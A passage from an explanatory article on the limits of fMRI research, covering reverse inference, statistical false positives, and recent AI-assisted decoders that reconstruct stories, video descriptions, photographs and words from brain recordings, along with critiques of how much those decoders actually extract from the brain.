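| Seeing places | Scenes minus faces or objects | Parahippocampal place area, also on the underside of the brain | Very strong; visible in most individuals |
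| Language | Sentences minus made-up words | Frontal and temporal regions, mostly on the left | Very strong; visible in most individuals |
| Calculation | Sums minus reading digits | Around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe | Strong, but many other tasks activate the same area |
| Remembering one's own past | Recalling events minus a task without personal memories | Hippocampus and regions along the brain's midline | Strong, but overlaps with the default mode network |
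| Undirected thought | Rest minus a demanding task | Default mode network | Very strong as a pattern, but hard to interpret |

Large surveys of the literature reproduce several of these maps. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues, 2017) applied a statistical model to more than 11,000 published fMRI studies to find words that tend to appear in the abstracts of studies reporting activity in a particular part of the brain. About half of the 200 resulting pairings were clearly interpretable, including faces with the fusiform face area, memory with the hippocampus, and several aspects of language with regions on the left side of the brain.

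The survey's results for calculation are less encouraging. Ten pairings overlapped along the intraparietal sulcus, including visual and spatial processing, working memory (holding information in mind for a short time) and doing a task of any kind. Activity there while someone adds 36 and 59 might reflect the addition, keeping 59 in mind, or just concentrating.

Finer claims about language are also less well supported than the overall map. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple-Demand Network* pools 561 studies of verbal meaning. The right inferior frontal gyrus responded reliably to sentences and stories but not to single words or word pairs, which suggests that it specializes in longer passages. But when the researchers compared the two sets of studies directly, they found no significant difference in that region. A response can be statistically significant in one condition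 and fall just short of significance in another even if the two responses are almost equal.

Researchers found the default mode network by reversing the subtraction to look for decreases in blood flow. Petersen and colleagues had reported only increases. The decreases appeared in much the same places during very different tasks. These regions lie along the midline at the front and back of the brain, and towards the back of the parietal lobe on each side. In 2001 Marcus Raichle, who had worked on the word experiments, and several colleagues proposed that the regions belong to a default mode of brain function, which people leave when they start a demanding task. Poldrack and Yarkoni count the network among imaging's real discoveries.

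It also makes rest an awkward control condition. A volunteer told to lie still may well think about last summer, so subtracting activity at rest from activity during a memory task will remove some of the activity related to remembering. Epp and colleagues' measurements of oxygen use also leave it uncertain whether these regions are actually less active during a demanding task.

### Reverse inference

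Researchers made all these maps by starting from a known task and looking for the region that responds. People often want to do the opposite and work out what someone is thinking from which region is active. This is called reverse inference: concluding that a mental process took place because a brain region was active. The psychologist Russell Poldrack wrote the standard critique, *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), which admits that nearly every imaging paper does this, including Poldrack's own. For example, one team found more activity in the striatum, a region that responds to rewards, when rats suckled their pups than when rats received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

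This inference is logically invalid. Flu causes fever, but a person with a fever may have something else. The inference would be valid only if the region were active when, and only when, the process took place.

A similar inference underlies some research on how children do arithmetic. Children may say that they remembered an answer when they calculated it too quickly to notice. *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* uses fMRI to avoid relying on these reports. A link between growing fluency and the brain's verbal regions would favour recall, and a link with regions that handle quantities would favour calculation. Early parietal engagement did predict later gains in fluency, which fits the calculation account. But that conclusion depends on the assumption that these regions respond to quantities and little else, and the overlap that Rubin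 and colleagues found in the parietal cortex is a reason to doubt it.

Reverse inference can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) ÷ [P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)]

P(process) is the prior probability that the process is taking place, assigned before anyone looks at the scan. P(process | active) is the probability that it is taking place given that the region is active.

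Suppose a region is active in 80% of studies that involve a particular mental process and 40% of studies that don't. If the prior probability of the process is 50%, seeing activity in the region raises it to 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 67%. If the prior is 10%, the same activity raises it to 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), or 18%, so the process is still unlikely.

In both cases the activation doubles the odds, because 80% is twice 40%. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and it depends on how selective the region is, not on how often it responds. A region that is active in only 20% of studies with the process and 2% of those without it has a Bayes factor of ten, which would raise a prior probability of 10% to 53%.

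Poldrack worked out a real Bayes factor for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. The data came from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers. Poldrack counted those that reported activity within a 20-millimetre cube in this area:

| | Active | Not active |
|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 |

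The region was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, for a Bayes factor of 2.3. That raises a prior probability from 50% to 69%, or from 10% to 20%. Statisticians conventionally call a factor below 3 weak evidence. More than half of the comparisons that activated the region were not classified as language comparisons in the database. The factor also varied with the size of the cube, from 4.5 at a width of 4 millimetres to 1.7 at 40 millimetres.

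These figures probably make Broca's area look less selective than it is. When researchers subtract one language task from another, activity common to both cancels out. Small studies also miss real responses, and people may talk to themselves silently during tasks that the database doesn't label as language. Poldrack also criticizes the database's categories as coarse. Still, researchers who infer language use from activity in Broca's area usually have no better figures.

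### Voters and phones

On 11 November 2007, the New York Times published an opinion piece, "This Is Your Brain on Politics", about brain scans of potential voters looking at pictures of presidential candidates. Poldrack lists some of its conclusions in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. Pictures of Fred Thompson had increased activity in the inferior frontal cortex, which includes Broca's area and which the piece associated with empathy. According to the piece, activity in the insula showed that voters with a low opinion of John Edwards felt disgust, and activity in the amygdala indicated anxiety.

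Three days later the newspaper printed a reply from 17 cognitive neuroscientists, including Poldrack. They pointed out that most regions take part in many mental states and that the amygdala also responds to arousal and positive emotions. Amygdala activity therefore can't establish that a voter is anxious. They also objected that the study had apparently not been peer reviewed and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to check it.

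In 2011 the same newspaper ran another opinion piece, about 16 young people who had watched and listened to a ringing iPhone. Their insula was active, and the writer concluded that they loved their phones, although activity in the same region had been taken as a sign of disgust in 2007. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies.

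If the insula is active a third of the time, activity there can at most triple the probability of any mental state, even one that always activates it. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the volunteers loved their phones should have raised that estimate to no more than 30%.

### Can databases and context rescue the inference?

In *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004), Poldrack and Wagner defended reverse inference as a way of generating hypotheses, and Poldrack never argued that researchers should give it up altogether. Their main example concerned a decades-old disagreement among psychologists about whether repeating words by rote is enough to form a lasting memory of them. Earlier studies had linked the back of the left inferior prefrontal cortex mostly to the sounds of words and the front mostly to their meanings. During rote repetition, activity in the back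 part predicted which words people would remember later. Poldrack and Wagner inferred that rehearsing sounds does help to form memories.

This is more convincing than the voter study because there were only two possible explanations, sound and meaning, and the task made one of them likely from the start. Several philosophers and psychologists have defended reverse inference on these grounds. The imaginary region above was active in 40% of all studies that didn't involve the process, but it might be active in only 8% of reading studies that didn't involve it. For someone known to be reading, the Bayes factor would then be 80 ÷ 8 = 10 instead of 2.

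Finding the 8% is difficult because researchers need a set of reading tasks for which they already know, from some other source, whether the process took place. This is easy with faces because the experimenter chooses the pictures. But to measure how often a region is active when people round a number in a sum, researchers would have to rely on self-report, or on error patterns and response times, to tell when people rounded. The scan might add to those sources, but it couldn't replace them.

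Large databases help show how selectively a region responds. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) introduced Neurosynth, which automatically extracts the locations of activity and the psychological terms from published papers. Rubin and colleagues later used a larger version of it. According to Poldrack and Yarkoni, it showed that nearly every kind of task activates the front of the insula, but that the strongest associations are with switching between tasks and holding back a response. Neither love nor disgust explains this pattern of activity.

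But Neurosynth counts words in papers, which is a rough guide to what went on in volunteers' heads. Its results don't reliably show whether activity went up or down. They can also be circular. If researchers write about emotion because they saw activity in the amygdala, their reverse inference enters the database as evidence for later ones.

Other researchers use the pattern of activity across the whole brain, which is usually more selective than any one region. Poldrack and Yarkoni report that a decoder trained on some people was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of eight tasks a new person was doing, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This is good evidence that reverse inference can work when the list of possibilities is short and complete, but nobody has such a list for a person who might be thinking about anything.

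Such success also does not establish what the active regions do. In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which needs only a reliable sign of a process, from functional reverse inference, which also requires that the region carry out the process. Suppose one region does the adding and always triggers activity in a second. Activity in either region could be used to predict that the person is adding, but only the first region would help to explain how the person adds.

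### False positives

Every inference so far depends on the activity on the map being real, and an fMRI analysis can easily find activity where there is none. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels registered as significantly more active during the photographs than during rest, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

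The team used a threshold of *p* < 0.001, so chance should produce a false positive about once in every thousand tests. That comes to about 8 voxels in the salmon's scan and 130 in a typical human scan of around 130,000 voxels. Neighbouring voxels have similar noise, and standard processing makes it more similar by blurring the image, so false positives often form clusters that look like real activity.

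Standard corrections solve this problem. Researchers can limit the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the scan to 5%, or limit the expected share of false positives among the voxels they report. With either correction, the salmon's activity vanished. Bennett and colleagues also checked how many published studies took this precaution. In 2008, 74% of the relevant papers in the journal NeuroImage did, and between 60% and 75% in four other journals. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 posters did. Nancy Kanwisher, whose own research established the fusiform face area, says in Science News' *Trawling the brain* that many published findings "are unlikely to replicate". (The dead salmon has since reappeared in a critique of AI research.)

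Some of the corrections turned out to be faulty. For *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson analysed scans of 499 healthy people at rest as though the people had been doing tasks, so any difference the analysis found would be false. At the usual error rate, 5% of analyses should find one. The team ran 3 million analyses with the three most popular software packages. Tests of individual voxels stayed within the 5% limit, but tests of clusters exceeded it, finding activity that wasn't there in up to 70% of analyses in the worst cases. Mark Reimers (2016) discusses this figure in *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?*

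A cluster test first keeps every voxel that passes an initial threshold, then checks whether any of the resulting clusters is larger than chance would produce. To calculate the cluster sizes expected by chance, the packages assumed that noise is equally smooth all over the brain and that the similarity between voxels drops off quickly with distance. In real data, the smoothness varies across the brain and the similarity extends over longer distances. The resulting error was largest with a loose initial threshold of *p* = 0.01 and much smaller with 0.001.

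The original paper called into question "some 40,000 fMRI studies" and made headlines. *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) changed this to "a number of fMRI studies". In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols estimated that at least 10% of 23,000 published studies had used the loose threshold. According to Discover, Nichols thought another third had made no correction for multiple tests, which would make the problem shown by the salmon study more common than the loose threshold.

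In a reply, *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston argued that cluster tests fail when, and only when, the initial threshold is loose. They also objected that the imaginary tasks had the same timing for everyone, so the "false" activity might reflect something people really did at the same moments. Eklund and colleagues then gave each person different timings, and the error rates didn't fall. In one of their three datasets, the standard methods' error rates also exceeded 5% with the strict threshold. Flandin and Friston were right that the worst errors occur with a loose threshold, but "only when" is too strong.

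### One dataset, seventy teams

Even with valid statistics, analysts have to decide how to correct for head movement, how much to blur the images and where a region ends. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of these choices by giving 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular region was related to some feature of the gambles.

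*The Failure of Blobology* lists the share of teams that answered yes to each question. The share was 84% for one question, between 22% and 37% for five others, and about 6% at the lowest. At 37%, two teams chosen at random would contradict each other nearly half the time, and someone who read only one published paper would not know about the disagreement.

Yes-or-no answers make the disagreement look larger than it is, because teams with very similar statistical maps could still end up on opposite sides of a threshold. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) presents a method for combining the maps from many analyses of the same data into one result. But the method treats every analysis as correct, so it can't remove an error they all share.

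### Sample size and current practice

Small correlations are another problem for studies of how people differ, such as those testing whether people with stronger connections between two regions score higher on an intelligence test. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, examined data from about 50,000 people. The typical correlation between a brain measure and a psychological one was about 0.01, and a correlation of around 0.06 was usually enough to be in the strongest 1%.

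A correlation of 0.06 means that the brain measure accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation between people. A study needs about 2,200 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and more if it corrects for testing many brain measures. The typical study had about 25, and at that size only correlations stronger than about 0.4 count as significant. A small study that reports a link of this kind has therefore almost certainly overestimated its strength.

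This undermines many claims that a feature of someone's brain reveals their intelligence or personality. It does not undermine the maps of regions that respond to faces or language, which come from comparing two tasks in the same people. The differences in those comparisons are much larger, so a few dozen volunteers are often enough.

Statistical practice has improved unevenly. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* covers 388 studies. Uncorrected results had become much rarer than in earlier surveys, one of which put them at 41%. The median sample was 33 people, up from 28.5 in 2015. But among the 270 studies that tested clusters, 53% still used a looser initial threshold than 0.001 or didn't report one. Researchers have little excuse, because all three major software packages now support permutation tests. These tests repeatedly shuffle the data,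 or flip its signs, to estimate what chance would produce, instead of assuming how noise behaves. More teams also share their data, as Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues did, so that others can repeat the analysis.

*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) reports a more recent test of many teams, which used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygenation near the brain's surface from outside the head. In this test, 102 researchers submitted 38 analyses of the same data. At least 80% of teams agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the group as a whole. They agreed more often when earlier research strongly supported a hypothesis. When that support was weaker, most teams rejected the hypothesis, even though the organisers had expected it to be true.

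## Decoding what people see, hear or imagine

Comparing brain activity across tasks can show that a region responds to faces, but not whose face someone is looking at. To find out the content of a thought, researchers train decoders on the pattern of activity across thousands of voxels. Some decoders now produce whole sentences and realistic pictures. They rely on AI models that can produce fluent text and convincing pictures from very little input, so the output may contain less information from the brain than it seems to.

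### How to build a decoder

Suppose a researcher wants to work out from a scan which photograph a volunteer is looking at. The volunteer first looks at several thousand photographs in the scanner. The researcher then describes each photograph with a list of numbers called features. One feature might be the brightness of the top left corner, and another the activation of a unit in an artificial network that has processed the photograph. A linear decoder predicts each feature by multiplying the activity of every voxel by a weight and adding up the results:

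predicted feature = *w*₁ × (voxel 1) + *w*₂ × (voxel 2) + *w*₃ × (voxel 3) + …

Each feature has its own weights. There are usually more voxels than photographs, so some set of weights will reproduce the training data exactly, even if the scans are pure noise. Researchers guard against this with ridge regression, which looks for weights that make the errors small but also penalises large weights. If *X* is a table of brain activity with a row for each photograph and a column for each voxel, and *Y* is the matching table of features, the weights are

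*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty and *I* is the identity matrix. The researcher then tests the decoder on photographs that played no part in the fitting.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, point out a less obvious consequence of this formula. For any new scan, the predicted list of features *ŷ* is a weighted sum of the lists for the *N* training photographs:

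*ŷ* = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ (with *n* = *N*)

The new scan affects only the multipliers *m*, so if all the training photographs showed dogs, giraffes or aeroplanes, the prediction for a photograph of a bath would be some mixture of those things. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. It matters less when the training photographs are varied enough for mixtures of them to approximate almost anything. But *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) found that a small training set can cause the problem even when the training and test pictures come from the same categories.

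### Classifying, identifying and reconstructing

Decoders do three kinds of task, and a good score means something different in each.

| Task | Output | Example | Success rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | One of a fixed set of categories | "Dog" rather than "house" | 1 in 8 with eight categories |
| Identification | The best match in a list of candidates, which may all be new | This photograph out of 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
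| Reconstruction | A new picture or piece of text | A picture of a dog in a bath | Depends on how researchers score the likeness |

In the classic classification study, Haxby and colleagues (2001) showed six people pictures of faces, cats and five kinds of man-made object, along with nonsense pictures. Each category produced its own pattern of activity on the underside of the temporal lobe. The researchers could still identify the category from the pattern after excluding the areas that responded most strongly to it, so information about faces isn't confined to the areas that respond most strongly to faces.

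A classifier can only output categories from its training set. Kay and colleagues (2008) avoided this limit with an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a description of the stimulus. They predicted how each voxel would respond to photographs that the volunteers had not yet seen, then chose the photograph whose predicted activity best matched the scan. This method identified new photographs from a set of 1,000, as Shirakawa and colleagues recount.

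Shirakawa and colleagues also describe an early reconstruction study by Miyawaki and colleagues, which used pictures made of 10 × 10 patches, each at one of two contrast levels. Small decoders predicted the contrast at each location, and the team combined their outputs. After training on only 400 random patterns, the system could reconstruct crosses and letters of the alphabet. Its training did not favour letters over any of the other 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, so their shapes must have come from the scans. It is much harder to be sure that the shapes newer systems produce come from the scans.

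### Stories

Tang, LeBel and colleagues decoded stories from brain activity in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023). Three people listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) summary *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). The team used each person's recordings to train an encoding model that predicts the brain activity a sequence of words will produce in that person.

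The decoder also needs a language model, an artificial network trained to predict words in text. People say two or three words a second, but the BOLD signal is so slow that each scan mixes the responses to around twenty words. A huge number of word sequences, most of them gibberish, would fit the same scan about equally well.

*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) describes the solution as a beam search, which builds the text word by word. If the text so far is "she has not even", the language model generates likely next words, such as "started" or "been". The encoding model predicts the brain activity for each version, and the program keeps the few versions whose predictions are closest to the real scan. It then extends each of those by another word.

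The decoder produces paraphrases. When one volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". This gets the topic right but changes "I" to "she" and adds a claim that the volunteer didn't hear, since somebody without a licence may well have started to learn. UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* says that the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time, and that the team selected its published examples by hand. NIH reports that the decoder did much better than chance on several measures.

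The same decoders also worked to some extent without speech. When volunteers imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could identify the story from the output. This test is easier than it sounds, because a guess would be right a fifth of the time and a few relevant words might be enough to distinguish the story from the others. When the volunteers watched short silent films, the decoders described some of the events in general terms.

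The language model probably supplies the grammar and stock phrases in the decoded text, but it couldn't identify a story as being about learning to drive without the brain scans. Two tests that the team designed to address privacy worries support this. In one, they applied a decoder trained on one person to someone else's scans, and the results were unintelligible. In the other, volunteers heard a story while naming and imagining animals or telling themselves a different story, and the decoder couldn't reproduce the story they heard. The language model was available in both tests, so it can't have been the source of the story when decoding succeeded.

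NIH reports that the team could also decode most of the word sequences they had obtained from the whole brain using either of two regions alone, one towards the back of the brain and one at the front. Both regions therefore contain the information, although the brain may not use it in both.

### Videos, watched and remembered

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) decoded videos without training on brain activity from reading or listening to language. Six people watched 2,180 short, silent clips. Online workers had written 20 captions for each clip. A language model converted each caption into features, and Horikawa averaged the features for each clip. Ridge regression then predicted the averaged features from activity across the whole brain.

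This gives a list of numbers, and Horikawa's program then searches for a sentence whose features match it. The program starts with a placeholder for an unknown word and makes 100 rounds of edits. In each round, it blanks out some words or inserts new blanks, and a second language model fills the blanks with words that suit the context. The first language model then computes the features of every version, and the program keeps the versions whose features correlate best with those predicted from the scan.

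Horikawa tested the method on 72 clips that the decoder had not been trained on, averaging the scans from five viewings of each. About half the time, the generated description matched the right clip better than it matched any of 99 others, while guessing would succeed 1% of the time. Accuracy hardly changed when Horikawa left out the brain's language regions.

The volunteers also recalled the 72 clips, having practised pairing each one with a short written description. In the scanner they read the description, closed their eyes and replayed the clip in their heads. Using decoders trained only on brain scans from watching clips, Horikawa identified the right clip out of 100 almost 40% of the time in the best volunteers, though accuracy varied a lot between people.

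The decoder might have been picking up the written description, since the BOLD response to reading it would last into the recall period. To test this, Horikawa applied the decoder to scans from the reading period. Accuracy was lower than during recall for all six people, and closer to chance for most of them. Reading is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although Horikawa accepts that the effects of reading and recall are difficult to separate completely.

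The descriptions are coherent sentences, and Horikawa wanted to know whether their structure came from the brain or from the language models. The main test was to shuffle the words and see how well each version fitted the features predicted from the scan. If those features contained nothing about how the people and objects in a clip relate to one another, "a man washes a dog" would fit them no better than "a dog washes a man". The original sentences fitted better than all the versions with every word shuffled, and ranked in the top 0.001% of versions with only the nouns rearranged.

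This is weaker evidence than it looks. The program had chosen each sentence because it fitted the predicted features well. Shirakawa and colleagues' formula also shows that a linear decoder's predictions are mixtures of its training examples, which here were all features of well-formed captions. Even a scan with no information about relationships could therefore give features that favour normal word order. When Horikawa trained decoders on shuffled captions instead, the output was a jumble of relevant words. So the search doesn't turn just any set of features into good English, but the structure of the output depends heavily on the training captions, as Horikawa also notes.

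Shuffling the words also made it harder to identify the right clip from the descriptions, although the shuffled versions still worked reasonably well. So some of the useful information is in the word order, and a lot is in the words alone. But most clips show ordinary events, and someone who knew only that a clip involved a man, a dog and biting would almost always guess the right order. Horikawa suggests testing unusual scenes, such as a man biting a dog. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the information about who did what to whom comes from the brain. Horikawa describes the method as an interpretive interface, not a literal reconstruction of mental content.

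### Photographs

In *Brain-IT*, Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025) reconstructed photographs from brain scans of people looking at them. The scans came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each spent up to 40 hours in a scanner viewing thousands of photographs. Each person saw about 9,000 photographs that the others did not, plus 1,000 that everyone saw, which the team kept for testing.

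Brain-IT starts with about 40,000 voxels per person, mostly in visual areas, and sorts them into 128 clusters. Voxels in a cluster respond to similar things, such as a particular part of the picture or a type of object, even if they come from different people. An artificial neural network combines the activity within each cluster, passes information between clusters, and then makes two kinds of prediction.

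Brain-IT makes two kinds of predictions from brain activity about the photograph a person saw. The first kind concerns the photograph's layout, and the system uses it to build a small picture with roughly the right shapes and colours. The second concerns the content, such as a dog or a bath, and guides a diffusion model, an image generator that normally starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Brain-IT instead starts the generator from the small picture with some noise added, so that it keeps the layout and fills in the rest. A second diffusion model then tidies up the textures and faces.

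The table compares versions of Brain-IT with MindEye2, a leading earlier system. Pixel correlation is 1 for a perfect copy and around 0 for an unrelated picture. Two-way identification is how often the reconstruction resembles the correct photograph more than a wrong one, as judged by a network trained to match pictures with text. Guessing would score 50%. All figures are averages for four people.

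| System | Scanning per person | Pixel correlation | Two-way identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-IT | 40 hours | 0.386 | 96.4% |
| Brain-IT, layout only | 40 hours | 0.438 | 85.8% |
| Brain-IT, content only | 40 hours | 0.336 | 95.2% |
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 0.322 | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT | 1 hour | 0.331 | 93.0% |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 0.195 | 79.2% |

The most striking improvement is that a new person needs far less scanning. Brain-IT did about as well with one hour of scans as MindEye2 did with 40. It only has to learn a short description of what each voxel responds to from the new person's scans, because it learns everything else from other people in advance. With 15 minutes of data from one volunteer, it reached a two-way score of 91.3%.

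The two-way test is easy. A reconstruction that wins 96.4% of its comparisons against wrong photographs still resembles about 36 of the 999 wrong photographs in the test set more than it resembles the right one. Beliy and colleagues also say that these scores make the problem look closer to solved than it is. They ran a harder test on one volunteer's data, in which the reconstruction had to match the right photograph better than all 999 others. Brain-IT succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 23% to 26% for three earlier systems. Some of its failures had roughly the right content but the wrong layout, or the reverse.

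### What the image generator adds

A realistic picture is weak evidence that a decoder has worked, because a diffusion model's pictures look realistic whatever the scan contains. Shirakawa and colleagues showed this with two earlier systems that used the same dataset. One, by Takagi and Nishimoto, generated five pictures for each photograph and presented the one closest to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's activity across the test photographs, so the scans no longer matched what the person had seen. They still got convincing reconstructions by generating five pictures and picking the best.

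The dataset makes this easier. Shirakawa and colleagues found that its photographs fall into about 40 clusters, each summed up by a word such as "giraffe" or "tennis", and that most test photographs closely resemble some in the training set. When they removed a whole cluster from the training data, the decoder often failed to place any of that cluster's photographs correctly. On another dataset, where the training and test categories differ, the two systems turned even simple geometric shapes into realistic pictures of something else. An older method without a text-guided image generator gave faithful results on both datasets.

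Shirakawa and colleagues also gave the generators the true features of each photograph, without using any brain data. The resulting pictures had the right sort of content but still didn't look much like the originals, so even a perfect scan would not have produced a faithful picture.

Their tests predate Brain-IT, but the 40 clusters help to interpret its scores. If the clusters were equally large, each would contain 25 of the 1,000 test photographs. A system that always detected the right cluster but nothing else would then score 98.8% in two-way tests, because it would choose correctly against all 975 photographs from other clusters and, by guessing, against half of the other 24 in the right cluster. This is higher than Brain-IT's 96.4%, so a high two-way score doesn't show that a decoder has found anything beyond a category. But the same system would pick the right photograph from all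 1,000 only 4% of the time. Brain-IT managed 39% for one volunteer. The scan was its only source of information about which photograph that person was seeing, so it must have gotten a good deal more than the category from the brain.

The details are less reliable. In the table, the rough layout alone has a pixel correlation of 0.438 with the photograph, but this falls to 0.386 once the diffusion model has turned it into a realistic scene. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a blurry picture has no sharp edges to misplace. In Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, Roman Beliy calls the final tidying-up "beautification" and says that it can introduce details that don't come from the brain data.

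Beliy and colleagues tested Brain-IT by removing parts of it, but did not report what it produces from shuffled scans. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, recommends this kind of control: running the whole system on data that contain no information and measuring how much worse the output gets. Brain-IT might pass this test more easily than the systems that Shirakawa and colleagues criticised, because it derives its rough picture much as the older method that worked on both datasets did. But the team tested it only on the Natural Scenes Dataset, so nobody knows how it would handle unfamiliar kinds of picture.

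Image decoders do much worse with imagined images than with seen ones. *NSD-Imagery* (2025) tested earlier systems on scans of people imagining simple pictures. Three of the systems scored between 27% and 68% on two-way tests, depending on the measure; guessing would score 50%. Michal Irani, one of Brain-IT's developers, told Live Science that Brain-IT can't reconstruct imagined or remembered scenes, partly because imagination reactivates the visual areas only weakly and incompletely. Horikawa's method may have worked better on recall because it used features of meaning, which carried over from watching to recalling better than visual features did.

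### Words from magnetic and electrical recordings

MEG and EEG are fast enough to follow single words. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, combined recordings of 723 people reading or listening to a total of five million words in three languages. Their decoder kept improving with more data, and it did better with reading than with listening and better with MEG than with EEG. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a decoder's top ten choices included the right piece of audio 70.7% of the time with MEG and 25.7% with EEG.

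Part of the recent progress comes from using context. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), a decoder that handled the words of a sentence separately reached 9.5% accuracy with MEG, and one that handled them together reached 22.3%. These figures give each word in the vocabulary equal weight, so a decoder can't do well just by outputting "the". But the decoder also receives the time of each word. Long words take longer to say, so the timing may reveal something about the words even without brain data. The team therefore compared the MEG results with those from synthetic signals unrelated to brain activity.

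The latest system, MEG2text (Yang and Duan, 2026), ranked the right word among its top ten guesses 64.1% of the time, averaged over four sets of recordings. That is 16.9 percentage points higher than an earlier system. Some of the gain came from correcting mistakes in the earlier system's implementation, and some came from a better rule for converting brain features into words. The new rule raised accuracy even when Yang and Duan tested it on exactly the same features, so higher accuracy doesn't have to mean that researchers have extracted more information from the brain. MEG2text also uses a language model to help choose the words.

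These MEG and EEG results all concern words that people read or heard. Inner speech, or talking silently to oneself, is much harder to decode. Sümer-Arpak, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech*, describe an attempt to tell apart six classes of inner speech using EEG. It was right 16.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Electrodes implanted in the brain do far better. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports word error rates of 26% to 54% when people silently said what the researchers asked them to.

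### What decoders need from the person

For all three fMRI systems, researchers must know what the person saw, heard or tried to recall, both to train the decoder and to test it. Even in Horikawa's recall test, the volunteers had watched the clips repeatedly, and a written cue told them which one to remember. Nobody has shown that the method works on dreams or wandering thoughts, as Horikawa acknowledges on the project's website.

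These decoders also need a lot of scanning. Horikawa's volunteers spent about 17 hours each on the experiments, about as long as Tang and colleagues' volunteers spent listening to stories. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* found that collecting more data from each person improved decoding more than adding people, at least with eight volunteers and 13.5 hours of data from each. Scanning people repeatedly on the same clip also helps. Horikawa's main results average five scans of each clip, although single scans also gave usable descriptions.

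All of this takes a willing volunteer who keeps still and pays attention. Tang and colleagues' tests suggest two safeguards against decoding people without their consent: a decoder has to be trained on the person it is used on, and that person can defeat it by thinking about something else. The first safeguard looks weaker than it did in 2023, since Brain-IT needs only an hour of scanning from a new person, or even 15 minutes. But the person still has to spend that time looking at pictures the researchers chose, and Irani says Brain-IT works only with people's full cooperation.

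## Whether the brain uses what can be decoded

If a decoder can identify the content of a thought from activity in a brain region, the activity must contain information about that content, but the region may not represent it for the rest of the brain to use. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if researchers can decode information from patterns of brain activity, that is strong evidence of what the patterns represent.

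An extreme example shows why someone might doubt that the brain uses whatever can be decoded from it. Suppose volunteers see either 36 + 59 or 36 + 52. The digits look different, so cells at the back of the eye respond differently, and a decoder trained on those responses could learn to output "95" for one sum and "88" for the other. It would be right nearly every time even if the volunteers never added anything, yet nobody thinks the eye represents the answer.

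### The argument for the dictum, and where it fails

For Ritchie and colleagues, a brain state represents something if it carries information about it and does a job in the brain because of that information. They reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum as four premises:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart, the brain activity contains information about the difference.
2. If a region represents something, there must be some way to decode it, since other parts of the brain have to.
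3. A representation is a state that carries information in a form the brain can use.
4. A linear decoder resembles the brain's own way of reading its signals closely enough that the brain could use whatever the decoder extracts.

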